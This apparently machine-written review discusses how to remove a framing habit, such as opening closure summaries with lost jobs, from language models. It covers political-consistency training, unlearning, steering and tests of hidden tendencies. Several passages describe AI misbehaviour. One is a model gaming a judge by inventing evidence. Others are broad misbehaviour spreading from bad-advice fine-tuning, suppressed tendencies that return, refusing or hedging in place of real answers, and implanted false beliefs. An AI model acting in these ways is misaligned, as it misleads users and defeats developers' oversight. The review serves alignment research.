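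Phan and colleagues test models on 50 pairs of subjects, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. A model gets the same request about both subjects in a pair, such as to argue that each is good. The sentiment consistency score comes from a judge, itself a language model, that reads the two answers together and rates how evenly the model treated the subjects. Another judge reads each answer separately and scores how well it did what the user asked. Phan and colleagues call the average of these scores helpfulness consistency, but it measures helpfulness more than consistency. A model that fully answered every request about the left-leaning subjects and refused every request about the right-leaning ones would score 50 percent, the same as a model that half-answered everything.

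Political Consistency Training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, a judge scores them, and a program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. About 500 of the training prompts ask how good or bad something is, and the reward for these depends only on helpfulness. Another 500 simply say "Tell me about" a contested topic. For each of these topics, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote two reference answers in advance, one with a subtle left-wing slant and one with a subtle right-wing slant. A judge decides where the new answer falls between them and how much substance it has. The reward is

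reward = points for balance × points for substance

| | No real substance (0) | Some substance, empty conclusion (1) | Substance and a real conclusion (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As slanted as a reference answer (1) | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Somewhat slanted (2) | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Balanced (4) | 0 | 4 | 12 |

If the program added the points instead of multiplying them, a balanced answer with no substance would get the same score as a substantive but heavily slanted one (4 points each).

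Neither reward works alone. A model rewarded only for balance can avoid favoring anyone by hedging, refusing or listing both sides, while one rewarded only for helpfulness can adopt whatever slant suits the prompt. Instructions can cause a similar trade-off. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the even-handedness guidance from Anthropic's own chatbot, sentiment consistency rose from 39.3 to 50.8 percent, but helpfulness consistency fell from 64.3 to 52.4 percent.

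Training with both rewards improved both scores for Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion weights.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment consistency | 20.9% | 61.5% |
| Helpfulness consistency | 51.6% | 95.1% |
| Even-handedness on a separate public test | 82% | 98% |
| Refusals on that test | 4% | 0% |

The best scores among the seven other companies' models in the comparison were 47.4 percent for sentiment and 87.6 percent for helpfulness. Gemini was the judge during training, but GPT-5.5 judged these consistency scores, so the trained model's result doesn't just reflect fitting to one judge. Three other judges gave the trained model lower sentiment scores, between 45.2 and 59.8 percent, but also ranked it first. All of these judges were language models using the same list of techniques that guided the training, so human readers might notice a slant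 that the list doesn't cover.

### Did the model keep its facts?

Phan and colleagues report that the training preserved helpfulness, but they don't report any test of general ability or factual knowledge. The trained model's download page on Hugging Face, *Qwen3-14B + PCT (Political Consistency Training)*, doesn't include one either.

Nobody has measured how often the trained model gets its facts wrong, which is a serious gap because the reward could encourage errors. The judge gives high helpfulness scores only to answers with specific evidence, such as dates, statistics or court cases, but it isn't instructed to check whether the evidence is real. A fairly small model could therefore raise its score by inventing evidence, though Gemini may have caught the most obvious inventions.

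The main test also measures the model's ability to use a frame more than its tendency to use one, because every prompt is a request for a one-sided answer. The "Tell me about" prompts come closer to testing that tendency, since the user hasn't asked for a slant. But Phan and colleagues used them only for training and don't report how balanced the model's answers were on new topics.

The training also didn't try to remove every part of a frame. To earn the full reward, a model has to reach a verdict, and even a qualified verdict makes a moral judgement, which is one of Entman's four functions of a frame. An answer that only listed the six facts about Harrow Point in a sensible order would earn nothing, because under the judge's instructions a description that never evaluates its subject gets no points for substance. A developer who wanted summaries without verdicts would have to change this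 part of the reward.

The training also changed the model's policy preferences. Phan and colleagues asked it to choose between pairs of US policies and placed the results on an axis where Bernie Sanders is at −11.4 and Donald Trump is at 9.7. The model's score moved from −8.1 to −5.0, although none of the training prompts asked it to choose between policies. The test doesn't show whether the model came to weigh outcomes differently or changed its beliefs about what the policies would do.

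### Is the midpoint another frame?

One objection is that the midpoint between two slanted answers is also a frame. Suppose one reference answer about the Harrow Point closure focused on jobs and the other on health. An answer halfway between them would present the closure as a trade-off between paychecks and clean air. Some residents might think the real issue is the long decline of the coal trade, or who should decide the town's future. Neither view would appear in the references or the midpoint. Training toward the midpoint would replace the jobs frame with a trade-off frame.

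The midpoint also depends on which model writes the references. If the left-wing answer is mild and the right-wing one is extreme, the point halfway between them leans right. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that a model would inherit any such imbalance. They checked the references with another judge, which found Gemini's two answers distinct enough to use on 97.6 percent of topics, compared with only 44.6 percent for GPT-5.5's. But the check measured only whether the two answers differed and leaned in the intended directions, not whether they were equally far from the evidence.

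On some questions the evidence favors one side, so an answer in the middle would be misleading. Phan and colleagues recognize this problem, and they class giving a fringe view the same weight as a consensus as a manipulative technique. They also told Gemini not to include incorrect claims in the references, but this doesn't rule out misleading selections of true ones. They accept that the midpoint isn't necessarily the consensus position, and suggest that developers could instead aim for the policy preferences of a citizens' assembly, a randomly selected group of people who deliberate and make recommendations.

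The best reply to the objection is that we can measure symmetry without deciding what neutrality is, because we only have to compare two answers, neither of which has to be neutral. If a model writes that one senator's views "evolved" and that another "flip-flopped", it has treated them differently, whatever the neutral word would be. A tester can check for this by swapping the names and seeing whether the description changes.

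This reply works well for the paired test but not for the training reward, which depends on a midpoint. The paired test also involves some judgement, because somebody has to decide which subjects are counterparts. Phan and colleagues, for example, pair Whole Foods with Cracker Barrel, and empathy with logic. If two subjects differ in ways that matter, fair answers about them should also differ. Changing only the names in an otherwise identical story avoids this problem.

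A bigger limitation is that a model can treat two sides alike and still have a strong frame, for example by discussing both gun control and gun rights mainly in terms of jobs. To remove a frame like this, a developer would need pairs of cases whose facts call for different emphasis. One site closure might eliminate 900 jobs and barely change the air, while another might eliminate nine jobs and cut the dust by half. The reward would be higher when the model's emphasis matched the size of these effects, and lower when it opened with employment both times. Nobody seems to have tried this.

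### Overshooting into the opposite bias

Research on stereotypes shows that training against one bias can produce its opposite. In *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used pairs of sentences, one fitting a stereotype and one contradicting it. Their method, BiasUnlearn, makes the stereotyped sentences less likely and the contradicting ones more likely, while keeping the model's predictions about unrelated text close to the original model's.

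Llama 3 8B went from preferring the stereotyped sentence 67.7 percent of the time to 51.7 percent, close to the target of 50 percent. Its score for general language ability, which measures how often it prefers a meaningful sentence to a meaningless one, fell only slightly, from 94.1 to 93.7.

The method needed several safeguards to reach 50 percent without going past it. It mixes some contradicting sentences into the set to forget, and it swaps the two sets if the score for one kind of bias falls below 50 percent during training. The researchers then removed parts of the method one at a time and used each version to train GPT-2 Large, an older and smaller model, for 1,000 steps.

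| Version | Preference for stereotypes (target 50%) | Language ability |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 53.7% | 93.0 |
| Without the term for unrelated text | 43.1% | 88.2 |
| Without contradicting sentences in the forget set | 44.7% | 86.8 |
| Without training on contradicting sentences to retain | 47.6% | 57.7 |

Every reduced version ended up preferring the contradicting sentences and lost some language ability. A developer who penalized a model for opening its answers with lost jobs could overshoot in the same way and get a model that always opens with health.

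It would also be harder to know when to stop training. A score of 50 percent is a sensible target for stereotypes, although a model could reach it by being strongly biased in opposite directions on different sentences. A frame has no similar target. A model that led with jobs in a random half of its summaries would be no better than one that always did, because its emphasis still wouldn't depend on what had happened.

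### Unlearning a direction

Unlearning usually combines two goals, one for the examples to forget and one for the retain set:

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

Training minimizes the total, and α sets how much the retain set counts. RMU, a common method for removing dangerous knowledge, pushes the activations for dangerous text toward a random direction and keeps those for the retain set close to where they were.

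Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, found that an objective of this kind barely works on toxic language. Their own version, designed for dangerous knowledge, reduced toxicity by only 2 to 3 percent. They then designed another objective for toxicity. They trained a probe to detect toxic text at each of nine layers, and trained the model to bring the activations for toxic text to zero along every probe's direction:

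forget loss = (*h*₁ · *w*₁)² + (*h*₂ · *w*₂)² + … + (*h*₉ · *w*₉)²

Here *h*₁ is the activation at the first of the nine layers and *w*₁ is that layer's probe direction. The method reduced toxicity by 6 to 24 percent across four models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and the loss of accuracy on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, was limited.

Changing several layers mattered because the direction for toxicity differs between layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions at most pairs of layers had a similarity below 0.5. Changing one or two layers left toxicity close to its original level, while changing three or more usually reduced it further. If frames behave the same way, removing a direction at one layer, as Tam did, would leave much of the frame in place.

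To compare methods, Atil and colleagues multiplied a score for the absence of toxicity or dangerous knowledge by MMLU accuracy above chance. On toxicity, this combined score rose from 0.34 to 0.43 for Llama, but by only 0.02 or 0.03 for the other three models.

On dangerous knowledge, the method failed with Llama, scoring 0.00 compared with 0.29 for the original model. The score falls to zero when a model does no better than guessing on MMLU, so the training had apparently destroyed Llama's general knowledge too. An earlier method had the same result with Mistral. The best value of α also varied widely. For toxicity, it was 0.41 for one model and 78 for another, so a developer can't assume that settings from one model will work on the next.

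A frame should be harder to unlearn than toxicity. A classifier can often recognize toxic text from a few words, and a model rarely needs insults to state a fact. The jobs frame consists partly of facts about employment, so its directions probably overlap more with information worth keeping. The goal is also less clear for a frame, because text can be free of toxicity but every summary has to emphasize something.

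As with ablation, a value of zero along a probe's direction isn't necessarily neutral. Making the probe classify toxic text as very polite would do little harm, but making it classify a jobs story as a health story would replace one frame with another.

Like erasure, this kind of training could damage competence, because it changes how a model represents toxic text it reads. Atil and colleagues did not test whether their models could still recognize toxicity.

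### What preference training leaves in place

Rewarding better answers may avoid some of this damage, but it can leave the unwanted tendency in the model. Atil and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Andrew Lee and colleagues used a probe to find vectors in the later layers' weights that promote toxic language. Subtracting these vectors made a model's output less toxic. Lee and colleagues then used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better answer in each pair more likely.

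The model became less toxic, but the toxic vectors hardly changed. Many small changes elsewhere in the model shifted its activations so that they no longer triggered those vectors.

Political Consistency Training also rewards better answers, so it could have the same result, but Phan and colleagues didn't examine the model's activations.

### Blocking a frame while the model learns something else

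The methods so far try to remove a tendency that a model already has, while others try to stop it from picking up a new one. The preventive methods could help a developer whose retain set comes mostly from a public health agency and who wants the model to learn the agency's facts without its emphasis.

*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes two such methods from 2025 and compares them with newer ones. One of these, concept ablation fine-tuning, projects the activations away from the directions for an unwanted concept throughout training, so the model has to fit the examples without using those directions.

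The other method uses persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits such as flattery. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a program can find a trait's vector from a plain description of the trait, by subtracting the mean activation without the trait from the mean activation with it. In preventative steering, the program adds this vector during training and removes it afterward.

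Pushing a model toward an unwanted trait during training can keep its weights from learning that trait. Suppose the health agency's examples would normally move the model's activations 4 units along the health direction. If the program supplies those 4 units, the weights don't have to change to produce them, and the model returns to its starting point once the program stops. If the program supplies only 3 units, the weights may learn the remaining one. If it supplies 6, they may learn −2, and the finished model would lean away from health. Real training is less tidy than this, but the method can undershoot or overshoot in the same way.

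A prompt can serve the same purpose as a vector. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) studies training a model with instructions to show the unwanted trait, then leaving those instructions out when the model is in use. This seems well suited to frames, because most models can easily follow an instruction such as "write this as a public health agency would". But *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) mentions a case in which inoculation also stopped a model from learning a trait its developers wanted. Riché and colleagues found that the unwanted trait can return when a later prompt resembles the training instruction, even if the prompt instructs the model to do the opposite.

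Their alternative is an inoculation adapter, a small set of added weights trained to show only the unwanted trait. The developer attaches it while the model learns the new task and removes it afterward. The researchers compared the methods in nine experiments where the training data taught a wanted and an unwanted trait together. In one, the examples recommended dangerous sports in French, and the model was supposed to learn to answer in French without becoming reckless or malicious in general.

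On average, the adapters gave the best trade-offs, and preventative steering did better than concept ablation. But the margins of error were wide, and methods that suppressed the unwanted trait more strongly usually kept less of the wanted one. Answering in French is also largely unrelated to being malicious, whereas the agency's facts and emphasis come in the same sentences.

### Blocking a closely related trait

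In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) ran a harder test, in which the wanted and unwanted behaviors were much more alike. A model trained to give bad advice on one subject, such as finance, often starts to behave badly on other subjects too. Ustaomeroglu and Qu wanted the model to learn the bad financial advice without the wider misbehavior.

They used a sparse autoencoder to find 20 features in the middle of Llama 3.1 8B that could both cause the misbehavior and stop it. During training, they added a penalty whenever one of these features moved further in the harmful direction than in the original model:

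penalty = λ × (movement in the harmful direction)²

The penalty is zero if the feature does not move or moves the other way, and λ sets its strength. The method reduced the wider misbehavior by an average of 93 percent across six kinds of bad advice. Performance on the intended task fell by only about 4 percent, and incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. The method also had a better trade-off than preventative steering.

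This is encouraging for removing frames, because it shows that training can sometimes separate two closely related behaviors. But when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained the model for longer, the misbehavior gradually returned, even with a strong penalty. It also returned when they froze all the later layers, so changes to those layers weren't needed to bring it back. They then found other features in the same layer that could produce the misbehavior, and blocking those as well kept it lower. Training on a health agency's examples might likewise lead a model to represent the agency's emphasis in another way.

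Blocking the wrong features would also harm the model. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, a 2026 study of medical prediction, reports that blocking features for irrelevant artifacts during training improved a model's predictions, while blocking the same number of features related to mortality made them worse. A feature that responds to dust could belong to the health frame, to the facts about the school, or to both.

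### Side effects that a knowledge test misses

Blocking can also have unintended effects on behavior. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) trained three models on data that encouraged them to make things up, while using preventative steering to stop them from learning to do so. They also measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

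| Model | Hallucination score with the strongest steering | Compliance with harmful requests, no steering → strongest steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

Training without steering pushed the scores for the unwanted traits to between 89 and 100 percent, so steering only partly prevented the models from making things up. Steering had a much larger effect on their willingness to help with harmful requests. MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 points as the steering got stronger, so a developer who looked only at that test would have concluded that nothing else had changed.

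The side effect happened to be good here, perhaps because steering undid damage from the training data. When Tang and colleagues steered against flattery instead, the changes were smaller and went in different directions on different safety tests. Each result comes from a single training run, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, a steady MMLU score is weak evidence that removing a frame has left everything else unchanged.

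### How far a trained disposition carries over

A developer can't train a model on every kind of event it might summarize, so a new habit has to carry over to events outside the training data. Some of the evidence is encouraging. Political Consistency Training improved Qwen3-14B's even-handedness on a test with quite different wording. It also made the model's choices between outcomes for different groups reflect a more equal valuation of people's lives. The typical factor by which its valuations of other racial groups differed from its valuation of white people fell from 38 to about 3. Liu and colleagues also found that the weight changes BiasUnlearn learned on the base version of Llama 3 8B worked when added to the chat version, reducing its preference for stereotypes from 66.0 to 50.8 percent.

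The content of the training examples seems to matter a great deal. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) experimented on older versions of Anthropic's Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehavior to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how the model should act and why. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

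This suggests that a developer should teach a model the reasons for choosing an emphasis as well as showing it good summaries. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes one way to do this, partly modeled on work by Kutasov and colleagues. A model answers questions with a constitution in its prompt. The researchers keep the answers that follow the constitution and train the model on them without the constitution in the prompt, so that it learns to follow the constitution unprompted. For frames, the prompt could explain that emphasis should depend on the user's question and the size of each effect.

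But Jack Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Ethical dilemmas may also be an easier case than frames, because a model can usually tell when it is facing one. A model asked for a three-sentence summary has no cue that its choice of opening fact matters, so it might explain the principle perfectly when asked and still put the lost jobs first.

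## Checking that the frame is gone and the facts remain

Suppose a developer has trained a model to stop opening its summaries of plant closures with lost jobs, and its new summaries look fine. The model may have lost the tendency, or it may only suppress it on requests like those in the training data, much as the small autoencoders suppressed a feature without deleting it. It may also have lost some of what it knew about employment. The model could write the same summary of Harrow Point in each of these cases, so the developer needs tests that distinguish them.

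### Five tests and their controls

| Question | Measure | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Does the frame still appear unasked? | Share of summaries that open with jobs, for new kinds of closure that cost few jobs | Closures that cost hundreds of jobs, where opening with jobs makes sense |
| Does the model still know the facts? | Accuracy on facts closely tied to the frame, in direct questions and in questions that combine several facts | Facts the model knew equally well but that have little to do with the frame |
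| Can the model still recognize the frame? | Share of jobs stories that it identifies | Matched stories without the jobs frame, to count false alarms |
| Has something else replaced the frame? | Share of summaries that hedge, refuse or always open with some other fact | The original model's summaries of the same closures |
| Does the frame come back? | Share of summaries that open with jobs after brief further training | The original model after the same further training |

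The paired Harrow Point items can supply most of the test material. It also helps to run every test on a copy of the model trained for equally long on neutral text, because Kamal and colleagues found that fine-tuning alone can change a model's scores.

Requests should vary in form as well as subject. Phan and colleagues point out that some slant appears only over several turns of a conversation, so their own single-question tests can't detect it.

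### Why general benchmarks miss the damage

Developers often check a model's knowledge with a broad test such as MMLU. Suppose 20 of 10,000 questions depend on facts closely tied to the frame. A model that forgot all 20 answers would score only 0.2 percentage points lower, which could easily be mistaken for noise.

Research on unlearning has found damage of this kind. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) used six methods to make Llama 3.2 3B forget the 1986 *Challenger* disaster, in which the space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. They then asked about things the model was supposed to remember, from other facts about the same shuttle to unrelated general knowledge. Accuracy on the questions about the shuttle, such as the year of its first flight, fell from 44 percent to between 0 and 16 percent, depending on the method. Accuracy on general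 knowledge was 86 percent before unlearning and stayed between 84 and 88 percent for five of the six methods.

These models had trained on a fairly simple retain set. A later experiment removed four topics in turn, using a retain set that included other facts about the shuttle. With the best method, accuracy on the closest facts fell from 44 percent to 38.7 percent. With the other four methods, it fell to between 17 and 31 percent, although their MMLU scores all stayed within a point of the original. A better retain set can therefore help a lot, but MMLU still wouldn't show which method had done the least damage.

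Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, found an even larger gap. They removed 200 facts from Llama 3 8B and checked 2,000 neighboring facts that should have been unaffected. With one method, only 14.5 percent of the model's answers about the neighboring facts stayed the same, while its MMLU accuracy rose from 63.3 to 63.8 percent. This result may overstate the loss of knowledge, because both the unlearning and the check used questions with the answers "Yes", "No" and "Unknown", and the model may have learned to avoid saying "Yes".

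Open-ended questions avoid that problem. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) tested a model from which other researchers had removed hazardous biology with RMU. They wrote harmless questions around keywords from the removed material. The model's MMLU accuracy had fallen by only about one point, but 45.7 percent of its answers to these questions got the lowest quality score, compared with none before unlearning. Ko and colleagues also trained another model to search for questions the unlearned model would fail. The unlearned model got the lowest score on 98.7 percent of the questions they kept, but they had selected for failures, so this doesn't show how often it would fail in ordinary use.

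Repairing the damage afterward is difficult. When Ko and colleagues retrained a different unlearned model on questions it had failed, it answered many of them better. But it also gave harmful answers to 10 or 90 percent of the prompts it had learned not to answer, depending on the retraining method. Similarly, using news articles to restore lost facts about employment could bring back the jobs frame. It would be better to identify the vulnerable facts before training.

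### Choosing the facts most at risk

One way to find them is to look for facts related in meaning or wording. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) describes three kinds of neighbor for a fact such as the historian Benedetto Varchi's birth in Florence. Direct neighbors are facts about Florence, indirect neighbors are facts about other Italian historians of the period, and syntactic neighbors share only the form of the question, as in "When was Donald Trump born?" For the jobs frame, the size of the terminal's workforce would be a direct neighbor, unemployment in the next town would be an indirect one, and "How many people did the ferry carry?" would be a syntactic one.

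Another simple method is to count how often each fact appears in stories with the frame. If half of all stories about a closure use the jobs frame, but 90 percent of those that mention the size of the workforce do, that fact is at risk of being removed along with the frame. A fact that appears equally often in stories with and without the frame is a better control.

The developer can also use the model itself to find facts to check. According to *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026), unlearning does more damage to facts whose activations are closer to those of the material to forget. *UIPE* (2025) compares two facts by the cosine of the angle between their gradients, which describe how training on each fact would change the weights. A value near 1 means that training on either fact would change the weights in almost the same direction. For example, a patient's diabetes diagnosis and the same patient's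 insulin injections may have similar gradients, because a model can infer one from the other.

*Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (Khan, Sarwar and colleagues, 2026) links examples using gradients, similarity of meaning, and shared names, relations and values, then uses those links to find more examples to delete. In one test on profiles of fictional authors, this reduced the share of probes that recovered deleted information from about 93 to 47 percent. A developer trying to protect facts could use the same links to decide what to add to the retain set.

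The developer should leave some of the vulnerable facts out of the retain set to test whether training on the others protects them too. Peleg and colleagues trained on half of the questions about closely related topics and kept the other half for testing.

### Testing recall, inference and confidence

A model that fails one form of a question can still answer another form correctly. After Peleg and colleagues applied RMU to the *Challenger* disaster, direct questions recovered only 4 percent of the facts. Reversed questions, which give the detail and ask for the event, recovered all of them. A developer who used only direct questions could wrongly conclude that training had removed the facts.

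If Harrow Point were a real town, a direct question would be "How many people worked at the terminal when it closed?" and a reversed one would be "Which coal terminal had 412 workers when it closed?" A question that combines facts could be "What had unemployment reached by the end of the year in which dust at the school averaged 9 micrograms?" The answer is 8 percent, and finding it requires connecting a fact from the health story with one from the jobs story.

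Some of the questions should also mention the removed frame. *RA²* (2026) reports that an unlearned model can answer ordinary questions well but become unreliable when a harmless question touches on the removed subject. For example, a developer could ask for the dust reading in a prompt that also mentions layoffs.

A model may also give the right answer but be less sure of it. Wei and colleagues measure this with entropy, calculated from the probabilities of "Yes", "No" and "Unknown":

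*H* = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + *p*₃ log₂ *p*₃)

Suppose training lowers a model's probability of "Yes" from 0.9 to 0.5, with the rest split equally between the other answers. The model would still choose "Yes", but its entropy would rise from 0.57 to 1.5. Wei and colleagues count a fact as known only if the entropy is at most 1, so they would no longer count this one.

They also tested whether removed facts could be inferred from others. They gave a stronger model only the related facts that the altered model still affirmed, and asked how confidently it could infer the removed one. Accounting for these inferences lowered the measured effectiveness of unlearning by at least 20 percent in most cases.

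Causal interpretations are hard to remove when a model can infer them from its other beliefs. A model might stop writing that the port authority's vote put 412 people out of work, but still believe that the vote closed the terminal and that the terminal employed 412 people. The causal claim follows easily from those beliefs. The developer can stop the model from making the claim unprompted, but probably can't stop the model from inferring it without damaging beliefs that may be true.

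### How deep the change goes

Studies of implanted beliefs offer a way to test whether a change reaches a model's reasoning. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.3 70B false beliefs, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They compared stating the claim in a prompt, editing selected weights, and fine-tuning on thousands of varied documents that treated the claim as true.

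They tested depth in three ways, which a developer could adapt for a frame.

| Aspect of depth | Test for the false belief about cakes | Possible test for the jobs frame |
|---|---|---|
| Use in other tasks | Write software for an oven, or estimate a bakery's maintenance costs | Design a web page tracking a town's recovery, or estimate what a closure cost the town |
| Resistance to challenge | Argue with the model over four turns | Tell the model that its training was biased and ask it to reconsider its summary |
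| Internal representation | Check whether a probe classifies the claim as true | Check whether a probe still detects the frame just before the model writes |

If the model opened its summaries with the dust reading but left health savings out of its estimate of the closure's cost, the training would have changed its summaries more than its reasoning.

Fine-tuning on documents usually produced the deepest beliefs. Prompted beliefs also affected other tasks, but often collapsed when challenged. Weight editing did poorly even on related tasks. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to strengthen prompted beliefs by training a model to accept facts in its prompt. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the beliefs still collapsed under repeated challenges. An instruction to avoid the jobs frame might be similarly fragile.

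These tests can give conflicting results. Beliefs instilled by prompting often passed the standard probe test even though the model abandoned them in debate. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text. Slocum and colleagues tested isolated facts, not values, so their results may not apply to a habit of emphasis.

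### Recognition and replacement

To test recognition, the developer can give the model jobs stories and matched stories without the frame. The matched stories are needed because a model that labels almost everything as a jobs story could otherwise get a high score. Asghari and Nenno ran a similar test on unaltered models. Llama 2 7B detected the nurturing parent frame in 18 of 20 texts that evoked it, but also in 74 of 120 control texts. Llama 3 70B detected it in all 20 and in only 18 of the controls, some of which may have contained it.

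The developer should also compare how well the original and altered models write a jobs story on request, because models vary in this ability even before any change. When Asghari and Nenno asked models to write texts evoking a particular frame, about 90 percent of GPT-4's texts did so, but only 55 percent of Vicuna 7B's did.

Removing one response doesn't determine what replaces it. In the test by Peleg and colleagues that removed four topics, four of the five methods left Llama giving gibberish in 25 to 84 percent of its answers about those topics. The fifth method, which trained the model to reply that it couldn't verify the information, produced no gibberish. Refusal is reasonable when the aim is to forget a fact, but when the aim is to remove only a frame, a model has failed if it refuses to summarize plant closures or now opens every summary with the dust reading.

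### Whether the frame comes back

Further training can show whether a model has only suppressed something. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) found that training on unrelated data could restore almost all of a model's earlier performance on questions about knowledge it was supposed to have unlearned.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a more controlled test. They removed a set of facts from Llama 3 8B, retrained it on four-fifths of them, and tested it on the rest. The facts were meant to be independent, such as the years of different historical events, so learning some of them shouldn't have helped the model guess the others. They calculated

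recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy after retraining ÷ original model's accuracy after the same retraining

For knowledge from the model's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent with all three unlearning methods, as long as the model had kept most of its other knowledge. For invented birthdays that the researchers had taught the model, the rate was below 35 percent with two of the methods. A developer who added a frame by fine-tuning and then removed it might therefore get an encouraging result that wouldn't hold for frames learned from years of news.

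A low recovery rate doesn't prove that information is gone. Deeb and Roger warn that each fact could remain hidden in a different part of the model, so that recovering some wouldn't reveal the others. Some newer methods seem more durable. After Peleg and colleagues used their method to remove four topics in turn, the model still produced no information about the first three. But removing more topics is a weaker test than retraining the model on some of the removed facts.

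Frames are harder to test this way because they are general habits. A model trained on summaries that begin with the jobs lost when a steelworks closes could learn to begin summaries of cannery closures the same way, even if it never had the habit before. Results from unrelated training are easier to interpret because that training shouldn't teach the frame.

The form of the unrelated text still matters. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that training on sentences about different people and companies could bring back removed facts if the sentences had the same structure as the original ones. The developer should therefore try both ordinary text and three-sentence summaries on a topic such as chess tournaments. If only the summaries bring back the jobs frame, the model probably learned to suppress it in that format.

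For related training, the developer could compare how fast the model relearns the jobs habit with how fast it learns an arbitrary one, such as opening with the closing date. Much faster relearning would suggest that the jobs habit was still there, although that habit might just be easier to learn.

### A scorecard for Harrow Point

Suppose Harrow Point were a real town in the model's training data, and a developer tried to remove the jobs frame from three copies of the model. The percentages in this table are invented.

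| Test | Original | Lost the frame | Hides the frame | Lost facts too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens with jobs when few were lost | 80 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Opens with jobs when many were lost | 95 | 88 | 86 | 40 |
| Direct questions about employment facts | 90 | 89 | 90 | 72 |
| Questions combining employment facts | 75 | 74 | 73 | 35 |
| Questions combining unrelated facts | 74 | 74 | 73 | 70 |
| Identifies jobs stories | 92 | 90 | 91 | 65 |
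| Hedges, refuses or uses another fixed opening | 4 | 6 | 7 | 30 |
| MMLU | 68 | 68 | 68 | 67 |
| Opens with jobs when few were lost, after brief unrelated training | 78 | 17 | 65 | 18 |

All three copies look equally successful in the first row, and their MMLU scores barely differ. The copy that lost facts did 40 points worse than the original on questions combining employment facts, but only 4 points worse on questions combining unrelated facts. About 36 points of the loss therefore seem specific to employment.

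The copy that hides the frame looks almost identical to the one that lost it until the last row. To measure how much of the frame came back, the developer can adapt Deeb and Roger's ratio by subtracting the rate before the further training:

share returned = (65 − 15) ÷ (78 − 15) = 79 percent

The share is 3 percent for the copy that lost the frame. With 200 summaries per test, a rate of 15 percent has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the rise from 15 to 17 percent could easily be chance. The conclusion that the copy lost the frame is still provisional, because a different kind of training might bring it back.

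### Which tests researchers have run

This table applies the five tests to the main studies of frames, slant and toxic language, with one study of factual unlearning for comparison. A dash means the test doesn't apply.

| Study | Subject | Appears unasked | Facts | Recognition | Replacement | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phan and colleagues | Removing political slant | Partly | No | No | Yes | No |
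| Atil and colleagues | Removing toxic language | Yes | MMLU only | No | No | No |
| Graham and colleagues | Adding slant by training | Yes | Math only | No | – | – |
| Tam | Steering by party | Yes | A few quotations | Only before steering | Partly | – |
| Asghari and Nenno | Frames in unaltered models | No | Accuracy of quotations | Yes | – | – |
| Peleg and colleagues | Removing facts about events | – | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |

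None of these studies tested whether an altered model could still recognize the slant, frame or toxic language. None of the studies on slant or toxicity systematically tested whether the model still knew the facts most closely tied to what they changed, or checked whether a removed tendency came back after further training. The nearest evidence on whether it would come back is from Ustaomeroglu and Qu, who found that the misbehavior they had blocked gradually reappeared, but they had continued the training that caused it. A recognition test would be the easiest to add, since it requires only paired stories and no further training.
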